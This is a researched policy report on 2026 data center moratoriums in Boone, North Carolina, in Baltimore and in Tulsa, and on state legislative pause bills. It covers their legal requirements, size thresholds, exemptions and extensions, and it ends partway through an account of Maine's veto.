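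Cherokee County found at least three cryptocurrency mines when it adopted a one-year pause on mining in October 2023. Buncombe, Madison and Henderson counties also paused mining that year. Henderson then adopted rules on where mines could go, citing their energy use, noise and electronic waste (Henderson County, 2026). In June 2026 its planners proposed extending the rules to data centers, explaining that such buildings can house mining operations.

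An owner can also convert a cryptocurrency mine into a data center. A mine in Marble, in Cherokee County, has switched to AI work, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*. If Boone had paused only data centers, a developer could have opened a mine and converted it later.

Not all of the earlier pauses led to new rules. Henderson now requires a special use permit for mines, and McDowell County prohibited new ones in January 2024. Buncombe needed a second year to work on its rules. Cherokee's pause expired without a replacement, and when a commissioner asked in January 2026 to renew it and add AI data centers, the board did not act. Madison's pause also appears to have lapsed.

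### The economic case and the mayor's reply

Supporters of a data center in the Boone area point to economic growth and jobs. The Central Pines Regional Council (2026), an association of local governments around Raleigh, says hyperscale campuses can add billions of dollars to the tax base and create a lot of construction work but usually few permanent jobs. JoCo Report's *Harnett County Imposes Moratorium On Data Centers* quotes a similar assessment that data centers would bring higher property tax receipts and some modest-paying jobs, and that recirculating cooling systems have reduced water use.

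Google has run a large data center close to Boone, in Lenoir in neighboring Caldwell County, since 2007. It announced a $1 billion expansion there in 2026.

"The economic benefit of data centers is overstated," George told The Appalachian. Governor Josh Stein has raised concerns about their cost to the state. He said in April that if developers build every data center now proposed in North Carolina, the owners will receive an estimated $450 million a year in sales tax exemptions.

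George also doubts the property tax benefit for Boone, because the town has little room for a hyperscale campus and a small data center would bring in much less.

### What North Carolina law requires of a moratorium

Boone acted under a North Carolina statute, *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*. It lets local governments pause any development approval unless the purpose is to write new rules for housing.

For a pause of 60 days or less, the local government must hold a hearing and publish notice at least a week ahead. A longer pause requires notices in two successive weeks, the first 10 to 25 days before the hearing. Boone published its notices on March 11 and 18. A council that wants to act sooner can start with a short pause and extend it later. The Town of Hillsborough's *Agenda Abstract* (2026) describes one such case, a proposal to extend a 60-day pause to one year. A local government can skip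 the advance hearing if there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety.

The ordinance must describe the problem, list the alternatives that officials considered and explain why those were inadequate. It must also identify the approvals it halts and explain how halting them will help. Boone considered one alternative, which was to rely on its existing rules.

A moratorium needs an end date and a reason for its length. Boone's ends on March 22, 2027, or earlier if the council adopts new zoning rules. The reason given for that length is thin, a single sentence asserting that the duration is "reasonably necessary."

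The law also requires a schedule of the work, and Boone's text is much stronger on this point. Staff are to study the effects of data centers in the first three months and draft rules by the end of the sixth. Public workshops then run up to the tenth month, with a hearing and final vote in the last two months. The ordinance in Marengo Township, Michigan, has no comparable plan.

Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, some projects are exempt from any moratorium, including those with a valid building permit, a special use application that officials have accepted as complete, or substantial spending in good-faith reliance on a valid approval. According to *Hit the Pause Button*, a University of North Carolina guide (Lovelady, 2023), a developer who submitted a complete application before the pause also keeps "permit choice", the right to choose the old rules when the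 town resumes processing.

These exemptions favor towns that act early. No developer had applied to build a data center in Boone, so its pause could cover every future project. Charlotte paused development after two data center projects in the east of the city had prompted a door-knocking campaign, and it had to let approved projects continue.

Under North Carolina law, anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a state court to block it, and the courts must give the case priority. The local government has to show that it followed the required procedure. The developer of a planned data center sued Chatham County under this law in April (Dixon, 2026, *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium*).

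### Is one year the legal maximum?

At the February meeting, Council Member Virginia Roseman asked whether Boone's pause could last longer than 12 months. George replied that he would support one year. Many officials treat a year as the limit. In Clyde, a small town next to Canton, residents wanted a pause of several years, but Mayor Pro Tem Frank Lay, an attorney, told them that a year is "sort of the outside limit," according to Smoky Mountain News' *Clyde enacts moratorium as broader data center fight builds*.

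The statute sets no fixed maximum, but a moratorium's length must be reasonable given the problem and no longer than needed to resolve it. A year may be a sensible rule of thumb, since many towns can rewrite a section of their zoning code faster than that. Kings Mountain, for example, gave itself 182 days. A government with a harder problem can argue for more time.

Several local governments in North Carolina have adopted data center moratoriums. Yadkin County adopted a two-year pause in August 2026, according to Laissle's *Yadkinville data center projects not affected by county moratorium* (2026). Cary, near Raleigh, approved an 18-month pause later that month, WFAE (2026) reported.

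Charlotte's council unanimously approved a 150-day pause on June 8, with the first half for study and the second for any changes to the city code. On October 26 it extended the pause to no later than October 18, 2027, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Together, the two periods could last 497 days, more than 16 months, although neither is longer than a year by itself.

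An extension has to meet a stricter test. The local government must have taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it promised in the original ordinance, and new facts and conditions must justify more time. Charlotte can show that it worked on the problem, since it commissioned a task force, held six public engagement sessions and partnered with the World Resources Institute, a research organization, on a report about the effects of data centers. The second condition is harder to meet, because needing more time does not by itself count as a new fact. The city would have to show that something it learned in the first 150 days changed the work ahead.

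### Watauga County and the permanent rules

Boone's pause applies only within the town limits. The town used to regulate development in an area outside them, but the legislature abolished that power and the state supreme court upheld the law, according to Wood's *Commissioners Unanimously Approve HILU Recommendations Before Moratorium Expires*. A developer could therefore avoid the pause by choosing land just outside Boone, unless Watauga County adopted its own.

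On the day of Boone's vote, the county commissioners unanimously scheduled a hearing for April 21 on a countywide moratorium. The county's ordinance on high-impact land uses did not define or regulate data centers. Staff warned that cool temperatures, available land and fiber-optic cable made the county more attractive to developers than many people realized. Planning Director Jason Walker proposed a one-year pause, and MountainTrue's *Take Action* (2026) urged residents to support it.

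It is unclear whether the county adopted the pause. *North Carolina Moratoria* still listed it as pending on April 30 and concluded that an earlier news report that it had passed had probably confused the county with the town. No later published account confirms either outcome.

Two other mountain counties adopted lasting restrictions without pausing first. Clay County prohibited commercial data centers in January. In August, Macon County's commissioners unanimously amended an ordinance to deter them, according to Perrotti's *Macon County moves to restrict data centers* (2026). Pauses remained more common. More than 30 local governments in the state adopted one between February and August, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*.

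Boone's schedule called for draft rules by late September and public workshops through the fall and into January. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a draft or of adopted rules. The council had more than three months left before the pause was due to end. To extend it, the council would have to meet the same test as Charlotte.

The state legislature could also intervene. Lay told Clyde's residents in April that lawmakers were considering whether to take away local power over data centers. None of the western North Carolina candidates whom Smoky Mountain News reached supported doing so.

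## Baltimore: a pause argued from electricity bills

On March 23, 2026, the day of Boone's vote, Baltimore City Council President Zeke Cohen introduced Council Bill 26-0158, a one-year moratorium on large data centers. He presented it mainly as a response to rising bills from Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), the local utility. The council passed the bill on May 11, and a city study of data centers is due by March 2027.

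### The anger over BGE

The council had recently held a hearing on utility costs, where residents described bills of more than $1,000. Pryce reports in *Baltimore considers data center freeze as residents face surging BGE bills* that BGE did not attend the hearing and instead spoke to the media beforehand. "BGE bills have skyrocketed and residents across our city have had enough," Cohen said.

Earlier in March, BGE halted a transmission project at Baltimore Peninsula, a development in South Baltimore. CBS News' *Baltimore moves closer to pausing data center construction in the city* reported that council members believed a data center would go there.

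Cohen also made an environmental justice argument. He said that majority-Black neighborhoods already had worse air and higher asthma rates than white ones, and that data centers and their infrastructure often end up in those neighborhoods.

Eleven of the council's 15 members cosponsored the bill, according to the news site The Banner. Cohen wanted the pause before new zoning rules, but some people who shared his concerns thought a year of study was unnecessary. The Community Law Center, a nonprofit that represents neighborhood groups, had been drafting zoning rules with Councilwoman Odette Ramos since December. Its draft would allow data centers only in industrial zones and an office and industrial campus zone, and only with the zoning board's approval. Christina Schoppert Devereux, one of the center's attorneys, wrote, "We do not see the value in 'studying' data center zoning for another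 year" (Shen, 2026, *Trying to get in front of an issue that's dogged him*).

### How the pause works

The bill temporarily makes data centers a prohibited use throughout the city, according to its official title on the agenda in tldrgov's *Baltimore City Council* (2026). Because it is an ordinance, it avoids the doubt over whether a resolution like Urbana's could suspend a zoning code.

The council's land use committee amended the bill on May 7. Particle.news' *Baltimore Council Panel Advances One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* reported that one amendment would end the pause automatically after one year, and that two members, including Mark Parker, opposed this hard deadline. Another delayed the start by 30 days to give the city time to plan enforcement, according to Govly's *City Council Hearing* (2026), an automated summary.

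The bill also requires a nine-month study of how new data centers would affect the city's energy infrastructure, ratepayers, the economy, and environmental and public health (Baltimore Fishbowl, 2026). The Department of Planning is in charge of the study. State agencies and the University of Maryland's business school were due to finish a similar statewide study in September, according to CCAN Action Fund's *Data Center Moratorium Bill Passes Baltimore City Council*.

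If the city uses all nine months, it will have about three left to draft rules, hold hearings and vote. Several Michigan communities needed more time than that and extended their pauses. Baltimore's old zoning would apply again if the council missed the deadline.

It is unclear when Mayor Brandon Scott signed the bill. On May 13 the Baltimore-based NAACP (2026) credited him with signing off on it. A table in CCAN Action Fund's *Maryland Counties Are Pressing “Pause” on Data Centers* also dates the enactment to May, though that could refer to the council's vote. But WCBM's *Mayor Scott signed 29 bills this week* (2026), from late June, appears to include a data center measure. That could be this bill or a separate one from Councilman Zac Blanchard, which would keep data centers out of districts that use future property tax growth to finance development. With the 30-day delay, the pause probably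 ends in June or July 2027.

### What the 10-megawatt threshold catches

As introduced, the bill defines a data center as all or part of a facility used for remote storage, processing and distribution of data that is "capable of using 10 megawatts or more of electricity." Because the definition is based on capacity, a developer could not avoid the pause by promising to run a large building at low power. The Banner cites an estimate that 10 megawatts is enough to power 6,000 to 10,000 homes.

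The pause would not apply to the small computing center that Johns Hopkins University plans to build in East Baltimore. The center would cover 25,000 square feet and draw less than 10 megawatts, though the university's spokesman could not give the exact figure. If it used as much power per square foot as the Monterey Park project, it would draw about 6 megawatts, the amount used by 3,600 to 6,000 homes.

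A project in Woodlawn, just outside the city in Baltimore County, would draw 150 megawatts on 42 acres, according to Nature Forward's *Woodlawn Data Center, Baltimore, MD*. That is about 25 times the estimate for Hopkins and enough power for 90,000 to 150,000 homes. The city's bill would prohibit a project like it inside Baltimore.

Developers may be able to avoid the threshold by splitting a project. Two 9-megawatt buildings on neighboring lots would together draw 18 megawatts, but each would be below the limit. The Community Law Center's draft defines a data center as "a building or group of buildings," which would make splitting harder. The draft would also regulate data centers that serve another use on the same site and draw no more than 1 megawatt.

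Tom Whelley of the Baltimore Development Corporation, the city's economic development agency, asked for a higher threshold of 25 megawatts, the level the state uses. He feared that the bill would catch large projects that weren't data centers. Cohen replied that an amendment already made clear that it wouldn't, WCBM's *Baltimore City Council considers data center moratorium* reported. The committee kept the limit at 10 megawatts.

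### Hospitals and Johns Hopkins

Hospitals and universities also run large computer systems, and the committee discussed amendments to exclude hospitals and research institutions. A big medical campus may draw more than 10 megawatts in total, but most of it would go to things other than data processing. The definition lets the city count only the part of a facility that works as a data center.

Two Johns Hopkins University projects worried residents. The day before the committee hearing, a state board approved about $9 million for the East Baltimore center, part of a $192 million expansion of the university's research computing, according to the Miami Herald's *Johns Hopkins advances $192M data center as Baltimore debates moratorium*. The university said the center would support research in fields such as public health, engineering and astronomy, and would use cooling technology that wastes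 less energy. Hopkins has run a research computing center on the same campus since 2015.

The more bitter dispute was over Johns Hopkins University's Data Science and AI Institute, two four-story buildings totaling 500,000 square feet beside its main campus. About 1,800 people signed a petition against the project, and some neighbors feared it would later become a data center. Hopkins has repeatedly denied this. It says the buildings are for offices, labs and classrooms and should use no more electricity than typical academic buildings.

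At a December 2025 meeting of the city's spending board, Cohen asked Hopkins to repeat that promise, then voted to let the university make the street and tree changes the project needed. By late March Hopkins had still not put the promise in writing, which angered Hillary Gonzalez of the group Sacred Parks and Waterways. The moratorium would stop a conversion to a data center of 10 megawatts or more, but only for a year.

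### Can a pause in one city lower electricity bills?

In his reported remarks, Cohen did not say how much the average BGE bill had risen. The $1,000 bills show that some households were struggling, but not how much a typical bill rose, because a cold month, a poorly insulated house or an unpaid balance can also produce a very high bill. One resident, Anthony Hudgins, told CBS News that his bill had gone up even though he was rarely home.

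BGE sells gas as well as electricity, and residents at the utility hearing also complained about its program to replace cast iron gas pipes. A pause on data centers cannot reduce the cost of that program. Large data centers inside Baltimore also cannot have caused much of the past increase, since the city did not have one yet, according to CBS News.

Data centers elsewhere can still affect Baltimore's electricity bills. BGE's customers get their power through PJM, whose grid and electricity market cover all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., including Loudoun County, Virginia. Demand across PJM peaked at about 160,000 megawatts in 2025. A 150-megawatt data center would add about 0.1 percent to that anywhere in the region, so Baltimore's pause wouldn't reduce total demand if the project moved to Virginia.

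Location matters somewhat more when transmission lines into an area are full, because prices there can rise above the rest of the region's. Keeping a very large user out of Baltimore could then help BGE's customers. But BGE also serves the surrounding counties, where the city's moratorium does not apply. The pause might prevent a small future increase, but it is very unlikely to lower anyone's current bill.

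Supporters can reply that the pause was about who would pay for new equipment and where data centers would go. A large data center may need a new substation or transmission line, and households could have to pay part of the cost. Cohen wanted large users to pay for these upgrades, according to Hoodline (2026). BGE agreed in principle. It promised "strong guardrails" so that large users would pay for the infrastructure they needed, w.media's *Baltimore Council proposes one-year moratorium on data centers* reported. But CBS News described BGE's commitment as covering only most of the costs, so other customers could still have to pay some of them.

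This is a better argument than the one about current bills, but the state has most of the control over electricity rates. In April, Maryland's legislature passed the Utility RELIEF Act, which makes data centers pay a special rate for the demands they put on the electric system. The Banner reported that the act also blocked the plan for a data center at Baltimore Peninsula, so the city's best-known proposal was stopped before the council voted.

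Location is the strongest reason for the pause because the city does control zoning. It can keep data centers and their diesel generators away from neighborhoods with high asthma rates, regardless of power prices. Business groups warned the committee not to discourage investment and jobs, according to WMAR's *Baltimore City Council committee advances bill to pause new data center development*. Clear rules on location would ease some of that concern because developers would know where they could build.

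### The counties that paused first

Prince George's County, next to Washington, had already tried a study and a pause. Protests over a plan to turn the closed Landover Mall into a hyperscale data center led the county to create a task force, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. The county council set it up in April 2025 to examine energy demand, costs to ratepayers, the environment and quality of life, according to the task force's *Qualified Data Centers in Prince George's County* (2025). In September the council added a pause of up to 180 days, which the county executive extended by order in January 2026, according to *Maryland Moratoria*, an inventory of local measures.

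The task force delivered a 464-page report in November 2025. It recommended community input, agreements on benefits for neighbors, and zoning to keep data centers away from homes and environmentally sensitive areas. Yet eight months later, in July 2026, the county adopted a new two-year moratorium. The study evidently did not lead quickly to finished rules, which is a bad sign for Baltimore's three-month window.

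Baltimore County, which has a separate government from the city, adopted its pause on February 2, 2026. County officials worried that a 2024 law had opened too much land to data centers before anyone had studied the effects. The pause would end on January 1, 2027, or 90 days after the planning board submitted its study, whichever came first.

The pause stopped the Woodlawn project, whose developer had planned to start construction in June or July. The developer's lawyer, Christopher Mudd, told the council that his client was close to a deal with a data center operator. The Banner reported that the Maryland Tech Council, trade organizations and labor unions joined him in asking for a shorter pause, warning that the county could lose jobs and tax revenue if the pause was long. Councilman Izzy Patoka proposed an amendment to end the pause on August 30, but the council rejected it 5 to 2.

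County staff presented their study in July and recommended strict rules, including a ban on data centers near schools, homes, parks and day cares, according to WMAR's *Report on data centers in Baltimore County recommends strict regulations*. On September 22 the council extended the pause by a year anyway, as Bansil (2026) reported in *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*. The pause now lasts through the end of 2027, so Woodlawn's developer must wait almost two years from the first vote.

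Elsewhere in Maryland, Carroll County adopted a one-year pause in February, and Howard County adopted a 17-month pause in June. Montgomery County's executive ordered a six-month halt on permit applications in June, and the county council then considered extending the pause to 18 months and capping the size of data centers, according to the law firm Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). In September, Anne Arundel County chose a 15-month pause over a permanent ban and exempted expansions of existing data centers, according to Gellman's *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban* (2026).

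The city of Baltimore and the counties of Baltimore, Prince George's, Montgomery and Howard had about 3.8 million residents in the 2020 census, roughly 60 percent of Maryland's population. Their pauses make it much harder for a developer to avoid Baltimore's moratorium by moving a short distance, though developers can still build in other states on the same power grid.

### The study and the fight over permanent rules

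While the planning department worked on its study, Councilmember Phylicia Porter proposed permanent rules. Her bill, 26-0174, would make data centers a conditional use. Each project would need a health equity assessment, public input and a city council vote.

Dozens of residents came to a planning commission hearing on August 27, many to oppose the bill. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Baltimore residents fight City Council over controversial data center bill*, these opponents wanted a full ban, and one compared the bill to letting only the right vampires into the city. Some feared that the council now saw data centers as inevitable.

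Porter replied that her bill "does not greenlight data centers." She worried that the federal government might challenge the moratorium and leave the city without protection, according to WMAR's *Debate over data centers returns to Baltimore City as neighbors oppose legislation*. The commissioners did not share that worry and declined to support the bill, but they agreed to include a health equity assessment in the study.

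Porter is right that the city needs permanent rules before the moratorium expires, even if nobody challenges it. The residents who asked for patience also had a point, because the council had ordered the study to find out what those rules should be. The council could address both concerns by holding the hearings now and amending the bill when the study arrives in March.

The bill went to the council's land use committee on September 24, when residents again pushed for a ban. No published account from October through early December reports a council vote on the bill or any findings from the city's study.

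## Tulsa: a pause that exempted the project people were protesting

On March 25, 2026, two days after Boone's vote, the city council of Tulsa, Oklahoma, voted unanimously to halt building permits for new data centers until the end of the year. The vote followed a backlash against Project Anthem, a $1 billion campus under construction in east Tulsa. But the pause exempted the campus and a second phase that still needed rezoning.

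### A zoning class for quiet factories

Unlike Boone, Tulsa already had zoning rules for data centers. On November 6, 2024, its council passed an ordinance that added data centers to the code's class of low-impact manufacturing and industry (City of Tulsa, 2024). The definition, quoted in the Planning Office memo *City Council initiation of zoning code amendments regarding data centers* (Miller, 2026), covers any facility that houses computer systems, along with the cooling, power and security equipment. It has no size limit, so a hyperscale campus gets the same treatment as a small server building.

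Businesses in the low-impact class are not supposed to cause noticeable noise, smoke, odors or vibration beyond their sites. Miller explains that Tulsa's older data centers were smaller and did not have the effects people now associate with large ones. Planning officials told the council in February 2026 that when the first big project was proposed, the city received assurances that it would not disturb the neighbors, Orr reports in *Tulsa City Council initiates reevaluation of data center zoning as industry expands*.

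The class matters because data centers are a permitted use in Tulsa's light industrial districts. Councilor Lori Decter Wright asked what say the city would have if a data center company bought such land near homes. "I don't think we do," she said, as Maranon reported in *Tulsa leaders consider pause on new data centers*. The class also doesn't account for electricity and water use, two of residents' main concerns.

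Councilor Laura Bellis took up the issue after learning that a company, which the report does not name, "had asked us to change our noise ordinance." At her request, the council voted unanimously on February 11 to start a 120-day zoning review. Councilor Christian Bengel, whose district includes Project Anthem, supported the review but warned against "knee-jerk reactions." People could still apply for permits during the review, so Bellis also began looking into a moratorium.

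### Meta's name comes out after the vote

Project Anthem is older than the 2024 zoning rules. *Meta Begins Construction on Tulsa Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that it first came up in March 2024 as an $800 million project. The city approved it that year, and construction began in early 2026 on about 340 acres near 11th Street and the Creek Turnpike. At that point, the public still did not know which company would use the data center.

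On April 21, Meta confirmed that it was behind the project. It will be the company's 28th data center and its first in Oklahoma, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Meta confirms it's behind Project Anthem data center in east Tulsa* (2026). Governor Kevin Stitt spoke at the closed-door announcement downtown while about a dozen protesters stood outside. Mayor Monroe Nichols did not attend, KJRH's *META TO TULSA* reported.

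The council had exempted the project 27 days before the public learned it was Meta's. The Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported that Bengel had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Meta, so he probably knew. As he left the event, protesters accused him of "selling them out." He replied that the project had been "in every media outlet," although earlier coverage of the data center had not named Meta.

Meta expects to finish the campus in 2028 and promises 1,000 construction jobs at the peak and 100 permanent jobs. An earlier estimate put the permanent jobs at about 50, with an average salary of around $65,000. The campus will cover 2 million square feet, according to *Meta makes splash in Tulsa* (Morgan, 2026), an article for the local chamber of commerce. With 100 permanent workers, that is one per 20,000 square feet, a quarter of the staffing that Virginia's auditors described, though Meta may not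 be counting contractors.

Under the tax deal, Meta will pay only 15 percent of its property tax for 25 years. That should raise about $36 million over the period, or $1.4 million a year. Monterey Park expected about $5 million a year from a data center an eighth as big, though the two cities' taxes differ. If the $36 million estimate is right, the exemption is worth about $204 million, or roughly $2 million for each permanent job. The public does not necessarily lose that much, because Meta might have built elsewhere without the deal.

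Meta also promises to spend $25 million on public infrastructure and to pay the full cost of its electricity. "Oklahoma ratepayers are not footing the bill," Stitt said. The company aims to return as much water as it consumes. It is paying for sensors on 1,500 acres of Oklahoma farmland that should save more than 50 million gallons a year. Cheyenna Morgan, an east Tulsa resident who campaigns against data centers, called the industry's claims of a net gain in water "a lie." Savings on farms can count toward Meta's goal, but they do not reduce the amount of water the data center takes from Tulsa's system.

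### From 365 days to nine months

Bellis's draft, which the council first heard on March 11, would have lasted 365 days. She argued that the industry was changing so fast that the city might never have a full picture, according to KJRH's *Tulsa City Council to consider data center moratorium*. The Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported that she also wanted time to learn from a Cherokee Nation study of data centers.

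Councilor Phil Lakin asked for a 90-day pause, extendable if the planners had not finished. He worried that a full year would deter businesses that benefit from hyperscale data centers. "365 seems like a lot," he told Bellis in committee on March 25, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026). Morgan reported in *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction* that some councilors feared signaling that Tulsa was "closed for business." Lakin later told The Frontier, an Oklahoma news site, that data centers bring the city property tax and franchise fees that rise with electricity use.

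Jackie Dutton, by contrast, said she would "support a moratorium indefinitely." She objected that developers were putting data centers in underserved parts of the city, and expected her own district and north Tulsa to suffer most. She also doubted that data centers raise much revenue for the city as a whole.

Bellis agreed to nine months, which she thought would give planners time to write recommendations and the city time to consider them. All 19 people who spoke that evening favored a pause, though some came from outside Tulsa. The final moratorium ends on December 31, or earlier if the council adopts new zoning, and requires the planners to report about every 60 days. Bengel also voted for it, saying he did not want to open "the floodgates."

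A 90-day pause would have been too short for the work. It would have ended on June 23, and by late August the Planning Office had produced only one report. Lakin's plan allowed extensions, and a vote every three months might have pushed the planners to work faster. But developers would probably have waited just as long, with less idea of when they could apply.

### What the pause stopped

The draft would bar the city from accepting, processing or issuing building permits for data centers, according to its title (City of Tulsa, 2026). The title mentions an exception and an appeal process but no minimum size. It does not mention rezoning, so a developer could apparently still ask to rezone land but could not build on it.

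| Project | Status on March 25 | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Project Anthem, phase one | Approved in 2024 and under construction | Exempt |
| Project Anthem, phase two | Rezoning request pending | Exempt, but still needed rezoning |
| Project Clydesdale | Approved and under construction in north Tulsa | Not affected |
| Any other new data center | No building permit yet | Halted through December 31 or until new zoning |

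Project Clydesdale is another $1 billion data center, near the suburb of Owasso. The Tulsa Flyer reported that both it and Anthem were exempt because they already had approval. *Oklahoma Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local measures, lists only the two phases of Anthem as exemptions, so the pause may not have applied to Clydesdale because it no longer needed a new permit. Stopping either project during construction would also have exposed the city to a vested-rights claim.

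Tulsa's pause exempted Anthem's second phase even though that phase had no prior approval. Bellis's original draft could have paused it. Councilors added the exemption and shortened the pause on the day of the vote, KJRH reported. Lakin told The Frontier that letting projects "already in the pipeline" continue was an important consideration, and that the measure passed unanimously because it was a compromise. The exemption was probably one of the concessions needed for a unanimous vote. In April, Oklahoma City similarly exempted two pending rezoning requests from its own pause.

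The pause stopped no publicly known large project in Tulsa, because both phases of Anthem were exempt and Clydesdale was under construction. It did prevent new developers from getting permits under the 2024 rules. New applications were a real risk, because developers were already pursuing sites in nearby Sand Springs and Coweta, and Bellis said data centers could go into many parts of Tulsa by right.

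### The second phase collapses anyway

The developer wanted the city to rezone about 375 acres west of the first site for industrial use. City planning staff recommended denying the request, citing "insufficient justifications for the proposal," according to Oklahoma Energy Today's *Tulsa delays data center rezoning decision*. Bob Townsend, who lives across the street from phase one, knew that data center was coming when he bought his property, but he told KJRH that a second one within a mile "just doesn't make any sense."

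KJRH's *Tulsa delays Project Anthem rezoning vote amid community concerns* reported that residents filled the council chambers on March 18 for the planning commission's vote. The commission postponed it to April 1 at the developer's request. The developer's lawyer, Lou Reynolds, said he had asked for data and maps to justify the project. Resident Cheyenna Morgan called the delay "really disrespectful" to people who had taken time off work, and resident Bobby Ross said two more weeks would not change anyone's mind.

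The commission never voted, because the developer withdrew the request on March 30. A city spokesperson said the company was still considering options for the second phase, according to KJRH's *Company behind Project Anthem pulls rezoning application for Phase 2*. The same day, Beale Infrastructure withdrew its rezoning application for a data center in Coweta.

Public Radio Tulsa attributed the Anthem withdrawal to the moratorium. The timing fits, since the council had voted only five days earlier, but the exemption meant the pause could not legally have stopped the second phase. The hostile crowd and the staff recommendation for denial seem like better explanations, although the unanimous vote may have shown the developer how little support it had.

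The developer may also have lost its exemption by withdrawing. *Oklahoma Moratoria* describes the exemption as covering "one pending Phase 2 zoning case," and that case no longer exists. If the final ordinance uses similar wording, Meta could file a new rezoning request but might not get building permits until the pause ends.

### Sorting data centers by floor area

The planners' first report proposed three size classes for data centers, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026), which obtained the report through a records request. Small ones would have up to 20,000 square feet, medium ones up to 100,000, and large ones more than that. Large data centers could go only in districts meant for industry with moderate to substantial effects on its surroundings. Data centers under 5,000 square feet could still go in some office and commercial spaces.

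The report also suggested increasing the minimum distance between a data center and protected uses such as homes from 250 feet to 1,500. This could matter more than the size classes. A single house rules out about 4.5 acres of surrounding land at 250 feet and about 162 acres at 1,500 feet, so the change could close off many industrial sites near neighborhoods.

Floor area is easy to measure but a poor guide to power use. The Tulsa Flyer noted that a small building packed with AI servers can use more energy than a warehouse ten times its size. At the power density of the Monterey Park project, a 100,000-square-foot building would draw about 23 megawatts. Tulsa would classify it as a medium data center, though it would be more than twice the threshold for Baltimore's pause. Bellis called the classes a good start but wanted the rules to account for water and electricity too.

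Councilor Anthony Archie preferred to judge each application separately, as the Cherokee Nation's task force had suggested. Such reviews could consider a project's power and water needs, but they bring the uncertainty Nichols warned about.

Bengel was skeptical of the proposals. "You can't target a specific industry," he said. Yet before the March vote he had called data centers "an animal all its own" and suggested a special zoning category for them. He also wanted to see the effects of Project Anthem before the moratorium ended. Because the project was not due to be completed until 2028, the city could learn about construction traffic in that time, but not about the noise or water use of a working data center.

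### The deadline approaches

The planners expected to deliver their final recommendations in November. By the middle of that month, an extension of the moratorium looked likely (Potter, 2026, *Tulsa councilors likely to pass data center moratorium extension*). *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027* (Tomlinson, 2026) reported on December 2 that councilors expected to finalize the new rules by March 31, 2027. No published account through early December reports a vote on the rules or the extension.

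Extending the pause through 2027 would give the city nine months more than that schedule requires, which would protect it if the rules were delayed. The extension would not have to delay developers if the council keeps the clause that ends the pause as soon as new zoning passes.

Other Oklahoma cities also extended their pauses. On November 10, Oklahoma City's council voted unanimously to extend its pause through December 2027 (Fieldcamp, 2026, *City Council extends pause on new data centers through end of 2027*). On November 16, Broken Arrow, next to Tulsa, added six months to the pause it had adopted in June (Potter, 2026, *Moratorium banning data center construction in Broken Arrow extended another six months*). The cities could not rely on a statewide pause because a bill to halt data centers of 100 megawatts or more had failed to advance, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026).

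If Tulsa's council let its pause expire on December 31, the 2024 rules would apply again for about three months, even if the new rules arrived on time. A developer could then apply to build a hyperscale data center in a light industrial district without a council vote.

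## State legislatures: proposals to pause building and laws on disclosure

Oklahoma's failed bill was one of many. By June 2026, lawmakers in 14 states had proposed a statewide pause on data centers, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research group in New York. Only two legislatures passed one. Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed the first. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York did not sign the second, but in July she ordered a narrower pause.

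### Fourteen bills and what became of them

Bills to pause data center building spread quickly while legislatures were in session. In *VT Data Center Overview*, McWard (2026) told Vermont's lawmakers that the National Conference of State Legislatures had found such bills in six states on February 10. States Newsroom's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026) counted at least 11 states by March 6. The conference's count had reached 15 by July, when the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026) surveyed the bills. That survey adds Delaware to the 14 states below.

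| State | Minimum size | Proposed length | Outcome by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | None stated | To December 2028 | Not enacted |
| Maine | 20 MW | To November 2027 | Vetoed |
| Maryland | None stated | None stated | Failed |
| Michigan | None | To April 2027 | Not enacted |
| Minnesota | 100 MW | Until a state report, and at least to July 2027 | Failed |
| New Hampshire | None stated | One year | Failed |
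| New York | 20 MW | One year | Passed but unsigned; governor ordered her own pause |
| Oklahoma | 100 MW | To November 2029 | Failed |
| Pennsylvania | 25 MW | Three years | Not enacted |
| South Carolina | 5 MW | Until the legislature adopts oversight rules | Not enacted |
| South Dakota | 50 MW | To June 30, 2027 | Failed |
| Vermont | 100 MW | To 2030 | Not enacted |
| Virginia | 1 MW | Until utilities fill all connection requests, or July 2028 | Not enacted |
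| Wisconsin | 100 MW | Until projects meet certain conditions | Failed |

The size limits in the bills differ by a factor of 100. Virginia's bill would have stopped almost any commercial data center in the country's largest market, while Oklahoma's would have allowed a 99-megawatt building, twice the size of the Monterey Park project. A Kansas bill instead targeted only counties short of water, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*.

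Many of the bills made little progress. A South Dakota senate committee tabled the state's bill in February. In Minnesota, State Senator Jen McEwen said colleagues had denied requests for a hearing on the pause bill, Thompson and Richesin reported.

Legislators were more willing to pass other rules for data centers. By May 15, ten states had enacted data center bills, according to LexisNexis' *Data Centers Become Public Enemy No. 1 for Some States*. Many of the new laws concern who pays for power. Alabama now requires that contracts with data centers of 150 megawatts or more recover the added cost of serving them, so that other ratepayers don't pay it. Delaware went further in August and required large users to produce or secure all of their own power, according to the governor's office in *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026). These laws address the fear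 of higher bills without stopping construction, which probably made them easier to pass.

A statewide pause keeps developers from moving a project to another town in the state, but they can still move it to another state. The AI Now Institute cites a data center project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved into Mississippi, close enough to affect the same people's air and water.

### Maine: a veto over one paper mill

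Maine's bill, LD 307, would have barred state agencies and local governments from approving data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027. A new council would have studied the effects of data centers in the meantime. Almost every Democratic legislator supported the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Mills, a Democrat then running for the US Senate, vetoed it on April 24.

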